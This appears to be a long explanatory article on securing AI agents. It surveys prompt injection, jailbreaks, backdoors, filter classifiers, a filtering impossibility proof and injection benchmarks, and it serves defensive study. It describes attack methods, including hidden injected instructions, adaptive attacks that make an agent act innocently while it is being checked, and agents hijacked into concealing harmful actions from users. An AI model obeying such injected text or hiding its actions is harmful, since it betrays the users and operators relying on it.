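# How application security, identity, data governance and fraud disciplines apply to AI systems

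## What can be attacked in an AI system, and what do the four fields protect?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing and build products around them. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending an email or paying out money. In most respects an agent is ordinary software. It runs on servers, holds passwords, stores personal data and serves people, some of whom want to cheat its owner.

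Four fields that predate language models cover these areas. Application security protects code and the input that reaches it. Identity management determines who may act, and data governance determines who may hold data and what they may do with it. Fraud prevention looks for people who abuse a service through accounts that appear valid.

An example makes it easier to see what each field protects. Suppose an online kitchenware retailer uses an AI assistant to read customer-service emails, look up orders and issue refunds of up to $200 on its own. A human clerk handles larger refunds. This setup resembles a scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries published jointly in May 2026. In that scenario, one agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information, while other agents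 handle billing and refunds.

### One email, step by step

A customer emails to ask for a refund on a kettle that arrived with a cracked base. The order number is 4417, and the kettle cost $62.

The assistant's software first matches the sender's address to a customer **account**, which is itself a target. A thief who has taken over somebody's mailbox can claim refunds on that person's orders, and one person can open forty accounts and report a cracked kettle from each. Neither needs to tamper with the model, and their emails may be polite and plausible.

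Next the software assembles the **context**, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The developer's instructions, known as the system prompt, come first and include the tone to use, the refund rules and the $200 limit. The customer's email follows, so anyone who can write to the retailer can write part of what the model reads. The instructions are also worth stealing, because they show someone planning fraud where the rules are lenient. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites research in which a small set of fixed queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence of the conversation, recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain models and datasets.

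The email doesn't contain enough information to decide the claim, so the software fetches the order record, the returns policy and the product page from a data store and adds them to the context. This step is called **retrieval**. An attacker may try to add malicious text to the store. If outside sellers write their own product pages, a seller can plant a sentence that reaches the model whenever a customer complains about that product. NIST describes an attack called Phantom, in which a single crafted document in the store was enough to steer the output. Other attackers try to extract data. A model given database rows only to summarize them will sometimes print them in full if a user asks.

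The **model** now writes a short reply to the customer and a request, in a fixed format, to refund $62 on order 4417. An attacker may try to make it approve a claim it should refuse. Another may only want to waste computing time, by slipping in an instruction to carry out a long, looping task before answering. Others want to steal the model itself. Carlini and colleagues worked out internal dimensions and one layer of commercial models, which the makers had kept secret, by sending queries and studying the answers.

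In a **tool call**, ordinary code passes the model's request to the payment system, along with a credential (a secret key or token proving that the request comes from the assistant). An attacker can try to change the details of the request, such as the amount, the order or the destination, or can steal the credential and use it without involving the model. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, thieves obtain such tokens when organisations never change them, share them between agents or store them carelessly.

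Their support-ticket scenario begins with a third-party scheduling component that the organisation installed without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored at start-up, and from there the attacker reaches the billing and refund agents. Tools can also bring an attack into the system, because the result of each call is added to the context and the model processes it just as it did the email.

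The last target is the **log**. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests recording tool use and potentially everything the model receives and produces. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed calls can reveal them early. But a log that contains customers' emails is itself worth stealing, and anyone who has misused the assistant has a reason to delete the entries that show it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company has given an agent broad write access so that it can install updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

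### The parts that were there before the email

Much of what can go wrong that morning originates in work other people did months earlier. The training data is the text the model learned from. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produced and that determine the model's output. The retailer probably made neither. It rents a model or has downloaded one, and may have trained it a little further on its own old customer emails, which is called fine-tuning. The software packages around the model were mostly written by strangers.

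Training data comes from so many places that an attacker can add to it. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and NIST notes that attackers may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. Attackers often want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen word or phrase appears. In the retailer's case, the phrase could make the model approve any claim. An attacker can also build a backdoor into a model and offer the weights for download. Researchers have found backdoors that survive both fine-tuning and further safety training.

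An attacker who steals a model's weights can test attacks in private with full knowledge of how the model works, and can try to extract personal details that the model memorised from its training data. For packages and tools, the Australian Signals Directorate warns of "squatting", where an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate name or a very similar one.

An attacker needs only an email address to send the assistant a hostile message, but needs patience and some luck to poison a dataset, and access to the weights to change them.

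### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Suppose the kettle email ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to disregard the refund rules and pay $200. If the model follows it, this is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in their CV ordering the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. An injection is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, as in both cases.

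It works because the software converts the whole context, including both the rules and the email, into one long series of numbers, from which the model computes a likely continuation. NIST traces many of the weaknesses in these applications to this single channel for data and instructions. Developers use tags to mark which text comes from the system and which from the user, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models still cannot reliably distinguish privileged text from untrusted text. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, calls this result the bad news of their paper.

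Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which something typed into a web form runs as part of a database command. Willison (2025), *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, uses a strict definition under which there is no prompt injection unless somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text together.

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, as when a customer persuades the refund assistant to explain how to make napalm. Common methods include role-play, encoded requests, and translation into a language that the safety training barely covered. The customer wants the forbidden answer itself, whereas a prompt injection attacker wants to use the application's access to the refund tool or to other people's orders, and the victim is often an honest user.

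The wording also differs. A request for napalm looks bad whoever makes it, but "Refund order 4417 in full" could also come from the retailer's own clerk, so it is a problem only when the wrong person writes it.

In March 2024, Willison considered prompt injection far more serious than jailbreaking. He thought most jailbreaks led only to an embarrassing screenshot, whereas the damage from an injection depends on what the application can do. A translation program without tools might only start talking like a pirate. His point about injection still holds, but his view of jailbreaks was bound to become outdated, because jailbreaking a more capable model unlocks more capabilities.

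In practice the two overlap. An attacker can put a jailbreak phrase in an email, and NIST lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection. NIST also calls an attack direct if the system's main user mounts it and indirect if a third party does. The refund assistant doesn't fit that scheme well, because its customers are users of a sort but also outsiders whose emails the retailer's system processes. Since the model receives those emails as material to handle, it seems more sensible to count instructions inside them as indirect.

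### How each field goes about its work

People in application security ask whether some input can make a program do something its developers never intended. They trace code paths, the routes that data takes from a form field or an email to the operation it triggers. They review code, check inputs, attack their own products and write requirements that a tester can confirm or refute one at a time. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 such requirements in 12 chapters, including one to verify that agents' credentials change on a defined schedule. OWASP, a volunteer organisation, also publishes a list of top risks for language-model applications, which ranks prompt injection first.

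Application security succeeds when the flaw is gone. For example, parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot run that text as an instruction, whatever it contains. Willison (2025) was stating the field's ordinary standard when he said in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". An attacker will keep trying until one of the remaining 1% of attacks works.

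Identity specialists ask which principal is acting and whether it is allowed to. A principal is a person, organisation or program in whose name something happens, and the kettle refund already involves three: the customer, the retailer and the assistant. The specialists' tools are passwords, cryptographic keys, roles, registers and expiry dates, along with the rule of least privilege, which gives a component only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that developers give every agent its own identity and keys, and that operators reject any agent or key missing from a central register.

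Identity specialists want every action to be traceable to a principal who was entitled to take it. They also want no user or program to hold more authority than it needs, because a confused deputy (a privileged program tricked into acting for someone without privileges) could misuse the excess. For example, a calendar bot should not be able to see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

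The unit of data governance is the dataset, such as the retailer's archive of customer emails. The company needs to know where the data came from, why customers provided it, who may read it and when it must be deleted. The tools are inventories, sensitivity labels, access rules, records of origin and retention schedules. These rules can be broken without an intruder. For example, the assistant can properly show an order record to the customer who placed the order, but well-meaning staff may break the rules if they add that record to a fine-tuning set. Data governance succeeds if the company can account for every copy and use of its data and can delete what it has promised to delete. An agent makes the inventory longer, since the inventory has to cover users' prompts, the retrieval store and the keys to connected services.

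Fraud teams look at accounts. They assume that the software works and that somebody is giving it false information. They check an account's age and history and look for mismatched addresses. For risky orders, they can ask for a code sent to the buyer's phone or have the buyer speak to a person. They don't try to eliminate fraud, because every check that stops a thief also puts off some honest buyers. McKenzie, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, compares a new fraud director who promises no fraud to a marketing director who hopes to spend nothing on marketing. A firm that sells software at margins of 90% can absorb losses that would ruin a seller of game consoles, so the console seller may hold each customer's first order until somebody has spoken to the buyer.

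Card networks apply this attitude through a numerical limit. Under Visa's monitoring programme (Visa, 2025), a merchant counts as excessive once fraud reports and disputes reach a set share of its transactions. In the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, that share fell from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026, and in most regions the limit applies only above 1,500 reports and disputes, according to *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*, a help page of the payment company Checkout.com. A merchant with the same 100,000 payments and 1,600 reports in both months was therefore acceptable in March and excessive in April.

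The targets "no flaw" and "losses under 1.5%" differ because a flaw that anyone can exploit repeatedly can cause much larger losses than occasional false claims. Suppose the assistant pays 10,000 refunds a month, averaging $60, and one claim in 200 is a lie. The retailer loses $3,000 a month, and demanding a photograph of every cracked kettle might well cost more in lost customers. Now suppose somebody finds a sentence that makes the model pay $200 every time. Losses are no longer limited to one claim in 200, because the sentence works from any account, as often as anyone sends it, until the retailer notices.

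The assistant's parts fall to the four fields roughly like this, with several parts in more than one field's care:

| Part of the assistant | Field | What its people check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Fraud prevention, identity management | Does the history fit the claim? Does the sender own the account? |
| Context | Application security | Can text in an email change what the program does? |
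| Retrieval store | Data governance, application security | Who may see these records? Who can write to them? |
| Training data | Data governance | Where did it come from, and is this use allowed? |
| Weights and software packages | Application security | Are they the genuine, unaltered versions? |
| Refund tool and its credential | Identity management | In whose name does the money move, and up to what amount? |
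| Log | All four | What happened, who did it, and who may read about it? |

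## Why is filtering prompts not enough?

A prompt filter is a separate program that checks text going into or out of the model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It is the easiest protection to add to an assistant, because the model and its tools stay as they are. The refund assistant could have one filter for customers' emails, another for the records and product pages it retrieves, and a third for the model's replies.

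### Rule lists, classifiers and thresholds

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden phrases and patterns. For example, the software might drop any email that contains "ignore previous instructions". These rules take almost no computing power to run, and anyone can look up why a rule blocked a message. But there are endless ways to word the same request, which is why David C warns developers to be wary of blocking known bad phrases. A loosely written rule also blocks honest people, such as a customer who writes "please ignore my previous email".

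A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that replaces the list. Its developers collect thousands of texts, label each one as an attack or as harmless, and adjust the model until its output separates the two groups. It then gives each new text a score between 0 and 1. It can catch wordings that nobody thought to list, but it can also learn false patterns, such as treating any mention of passwords as suspicious. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts about security-related subjects. One detector flagged about a third of them, even though it had scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so false alarms should be rarer in everyday use.

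Somebody also has to choose the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a text. Lowering it catches more attacks but also stops more honest customers. Shire and Kim tried every possible threshold for the three detectors they had trained themselves. None of the detectors could reach an F1 of 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the difficult harmless prompts.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured the same trade-off on the text that agents receive from their tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for a set of office, travel and banking tasks to collect outputs known to be harmless, then planted attack text and replayed the calls. At its default threshold, the PIGuard detector flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs, enough to interrupt about 60% of the tasks. One of the flagged outputs was a message confirming a password change. When the threshold was raised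 to keep false alarms at 1%, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the attacks.

Other detectors did far better. One from Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on the harmless outputs at its default threshold, and it caught 82.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also caught every attack when Liu simulated a retailer's customer service and put the attack text in product names, which an outside seller could plausibly do. Its developers, unlike PIGuard's, had trained it on text resembling what agents receive. So a retailer that picks its filter carefully can expect real protection, at least against known attacks. Liu used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would get more through.

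### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. It would catch 99 attacks and flag 9,999 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of its 10,098 daily alerts would be real. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each alert, the service would need about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days.

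The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate (the share of prompts that are malicious), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The top of the fraction counts real alerts, and the bottom counts all alerts. In the example, b is 0.0001, d is 0.99 and f is 0.01, which gives 0.0098, or 0.98%.

In this example, reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. Perfect detection would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.98% to 0.99%, while halving the false alarms would nearly double it. For half of the alerts to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 10,000. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects intruders in computer systems, and concluded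 that the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits its performance.

A detector can have a good overall score and still produce mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector that ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless case about 88% of the time. At a threshold low enough to catch roughly 80% of attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases, which is 200 times the base rate in the example above.

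The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alert triggers. Freezing a customer's account is more serious than asking them to confirm a request. A company can also raise the base rate of attacks by being more selective about what it checks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of honest interactions. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of the interventions are justified. If one in 1,000 is, only 8.3% are. The paper therefore suggests checking mainly at high-value decisions, where attacks may make up a larger share of interactions. For example, the retailer could run its strictest filter only on emails that are about to trigger a refund of more than $100.

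### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best evidence for filters comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers set out to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers trained on data generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote sample prompts and answers for each category, and the researchers expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the samples and adding known jailbreak techniques. One classifier scores the user's input. The other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off midway. When a new danger appears, the researchers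 can amend the constitution and generate new training data.

They then invited 405 people to break a prototype, of whom an estimated 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The test used ten such questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. After more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, none of the 113 reports contained answers that counted for all ten questions.

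However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product nearly useless. A later version, trained with a constitution covering chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this later version. Anthropic has since said that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

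*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described the next generation of classifiers. Attackers had found ways to make a prompt and its answer each look harmless when a classifier scored them separately, so the new classifier scores the answer together with the prompt. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it required 50% more computing power.

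To reduce computation, the researchers put a simpler check in front of the full classifier. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the classifier, and the two scores together decide the outcome. This also helps when attacks are rare, because if the probe sends nearly every attack to the classifier, attacks are about 18 times as common among the exchanges that reach it as in overall traffic.

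The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Added computing, first design = 100 | Serious breaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
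| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the last design, and none found a method that got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic estimates that the design adds roughly 1% to the computation needed. The refusal rate was measured over a month of real traffic. If it applied to the million prompts in the earlier example, and the filter still caught 99 of the 100 attacks, there would be about 500 false alarms a day instead of 9,999, and roughly one alert in six would be real.

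The counts of serious breaks are too small to rank the designs precisely, since one more discovery would have doubled the last design's count. It also matters who is attacking. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and much effort. These filters seem to make an attack harder but not impossible. That still helps a lot with weapons, because Sharma and colleagues were chiefly worried about non-experts, who would need reliable answers to many questions in a row.

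Filters are also unusually well suited to the subject of weapons, because the text itself contains most of what a classifier needs, which is true of very little in a refund assistant's inbox.

### When the text is harmless

Like the kettle refund, "Refund order 1182" is a problem only when the wrong person writes it, and a filter that scores only the words cannot identify the sender. The retailer could also give the filter the sender's account details and the order record, but the filter would then be estimating whether the order belongs to the account. A line of ordinary code can look that up and get it right every time.

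More context doesn't automatically help a classifier, either. Liu gave two general-purpose language models the user's request along with each tool output, and asked them whether the output was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors did.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly warns that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of plausible story con artists tell. One example looks like a routine office email about a restructuring and includes a request to look up an employee's details and submit them to a website. The attack worked half the time in testing.

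According to OpenAI, filters in front of an agent do not usually catch such fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI gives no detection rates for this claim, and Liu's results suggest that good filters do catch most attacks of a more standard kind. Still, the comparison with lying fits the refund assistant well, because only the payment records can show whether a customer who reports a missing refund is telling the truth. OpenAI compares the agent to a human customer service worker, whose employer expects some customers to mislead the worker and therefore limits the refunds the worker can give.

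Some attacks contain no hostile text. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read and act on web pages where the user is signed in. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that another extension in the same browser could take control of it, and called this a confused-deputy problem. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks, with prompts it had written itself. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. This is about as strict as a prompt filter can get, since only nine prompts pass. The Hacker News (2026) called the change a real improvement.

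But the extension started a task whenever it registered a click on a particular button, without checking that the user had made the click. In July another company, Manifold Security, showed that a second extension could fake the click if it had permission to run code on Claude's website. The Gmail task would then load with Anthropic's own approved wording, so even a perfect filter would have found nothing wrong. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but it ran silently for users who had switched on a mode called "Act without asking".

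The Hacker News unpacked the current version of the extension and confirmed the flaw, which Anthropic had not patched as of 14 July. Manifold had reported it on 21 May, and Anthropic had closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* sums up the researchers' complaint that the May fix changed what could be asked without restricting who could ask it. Manifold proposed adding one line of code to reject clicks generated by a script. The flaw was in the extension, so it worked the same way whichever Claude model the user had chosen.

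Attackers can also spread an attack across several requests. Shire and Kim describe a standard detector as one that judges each text separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, some participants split a forbidden task into questions that each looked innocent. A filter that scores whole conversations may notice this, but it would miss requests spread across separate accounts, such as the forty that reported cracked kettles.

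A thief using a stolen account can get past a prompt filter even more easily, because their requests can be the same ones real customers make every day. They can ask which address the last order went to and then ask to change it. Any evidence of the theft is more likely to be in the account's login history than in its messages.

### Are there limits that no better classifier can overcome?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that nobody can guarantee that better classifiers will catch all hostile text. They prove that, for some possible models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

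The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to open, even with many computers working in parallel. In the classic version, from 1996, the key to a hidden message is r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two prime numbers. This is the result of starting with a number r and squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but anyone else must, as far as cryptographers can tell, do all t squarings one after another.

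A small example shows how the shortcut works. With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the primes can multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60. The full exponent is 2^10, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. So they only need to calculate 2^4, which is 16. With very large primes, the sender still finishes almost at once, while everyone else needs as long as the sender chose.

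Ball and colleagues then imagine a program that imitates honest users by writing innocent prompts, using a stream of random bits to help choose each word. An attacker replaces those bits with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the key that the puzzle hides. Until somebody solves the puzzle, the substituted bits look random, so the finished prompt looks innocent. The model has enough time to recover the bits from the words, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it must either let these prompts through or block innocent ones at nearly the same rate.

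This argument assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to open as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in. It also assumes that the filter has far less computing time than the model and no access to the model's internal workings. The last two conditions often hold in practice. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the later conference version, that Meta's Llama Guard 4 filter has around 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. A filter as capable as the model would be expensive, and its owner would need a reason to trust it more than the model.

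The most questionable part of the proof is the model it constructs, which looks for hidden puzzles and obeys the instructions it finds inside. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this behaviour is contrived. In *Lecture 18*, notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state explicitly that the theorem does not show that any given model in use can be jailbroken. The theorem also does not rule out filters as powerful as the model.

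Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body filtering models it cannot inspect would need a method that works on every model, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee. This argument is good when a regulator is dealing with a developer it doesn't trust, but weaker when a retailer is dealing with a supplier that has no reason to build a model like the counterexample.

A second theorem covers filters on the model's output, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that the harm is hard to recognise from the text, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem does not apply if a filter can readily recognise the harm, as it often can with a recipe for a poison. Anthropic's newer system also falls partly outside the theory, because its probe uses the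 model's internal numbers. This design is consistent with Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe.

Even a filter as large as the model, with full access to its weights, would have to check the retailer's records to find out who placed order 1182.

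## What does a security benchmark score leave out?

Suppose the kitchenware retailer is choosing a model for its refund assistant, and a supplier says that only 1% of attacks succeeded in its tests. The figure probably comes from a benchmark, a set of tasks that testers run the same way on every model to compare the results. What the 1% means for the retailer depends on which attacks the testers tried, how often they tried them and what the tested agent could do.

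### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known benchmarks for agents, simulates an office, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets 74 tools for reading and changing the invented emails, bookings and bank statements in these settings.

Each test combines two tasks. The user task is an honest request, such as paying a bill saved in a file. The injection task is what the attacker wants, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Testers put the attack text where an outsider could plausibly write it, such as the body of an email. They pair every user task with every injection task in the same simulation, so the bank simulation's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 cases. The four simulations have 629 cases in total.

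After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated records to see, for example, whether the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model to judge the results because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Testers also count how many user tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack, because an agent that does nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, likely in part because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

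In 2024, no model completed more than 66% of the user tasks, even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a detector reduced this to 8%.

Today's scores are much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in July, lists its browser results under adaptive attackers, a harder test than replaying old attacks. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for that model, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect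 ones, the kind a hostile customer would put in an email.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, which has grown to more than 900 pairs of tasks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) combines it with AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Some third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, so an agent can't do well simply by ignoring everything it reads.

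### Attacks designed for the defence

A model may score low on a fixed set of attacks because it resists attacks in general, or because its developers have dealt with the ones in that set. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this in 2024, and intended others to add new attacks to their benchmark, AgentDojo.

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes how CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of cases. The testers then wrote new attacks for this model, practicing on some of the tasks in a simulated office and keeping the others aside. On the tasks they had kept aside, the best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked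 in three other simulations that the testers hadn't used for practice.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same to 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching with AgentDojo's standard attacks.

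The attacks then adapt to the defence. In one method, a language model proposes attack texts, and a program runs them against the defended system and scores the results. The model then writes variations on the most promising attempts, and the cycle repeats. Another method also uses reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to get better at beating the defence.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
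|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
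| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

MELON runs the agent a second time and asks it only to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent still tries to send the same email as in the first run, the instruction probably came from the data and not from the user. Without any knowledge of this defence, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time. Given a description of MELON, the attacking model soon adapted by writing texts that told the agent to behave innocently if its task was a summary, and success rose to 95%.

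These percentages count the cases in which the search eventually found a text that worked, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The search had plenty of computing power and, against filters, could see how suspicious each text was rated. A dishonest customer would have neither advantage. But Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and people beat all 40 challenges with much less information. On a selected set of challenges, the participants had a 100% success rate as a group, compared with 69% for the automated search.

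### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many attackers who keep trying new ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large competition in which attackers found prompt injections and widespread policy violations in leading agents. The competition also produced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, whose results developers now quote when they release a model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next large competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its answer. In one, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the attack. The agent marks a message about a contract deadline as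 read and leaves it out of the list, so the user sees only a normal summary.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. But participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35%). A supplier could truthfully quote either number. The retailer probably needs the 35% figure more, because a thief can send many emails to find one that gets a refund on someone else's order.

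Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, succeeded 8.5% of the time, and at least one succeeded in each of the 37 scenarios. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

A count of successful attacks can exaggerate how many different weaknesses the attackers found. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns that many successful attacks may be one attack repeated. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies but not near-copies. In a sample of the successful attacks, they found 63 slight variations on one template, all from a single participant. The template, which presents the situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

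The competition gave attackers some unrealistic advantages. They could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they couldn't continue the conversation after the agent replied. Dziemian and colleagues therefore advise against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. The models are also older than those now on sale, and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

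### How many attempts, and how many tests?

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n fail. If p is 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker needs 69 emails for an even chance of success, fewer than two from each of the forty fake accounts in the earlier example. If p is 0.1%, the attacker needs 693.

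Real attempts are rarely independent. A 1% success rate could mean that every email has a 1% chance of working, or that one of 100 wordings always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, resending a failed wording never helps, but an attacker who tries all 100 is sure to succeed and can reuse the successful wording on every order.

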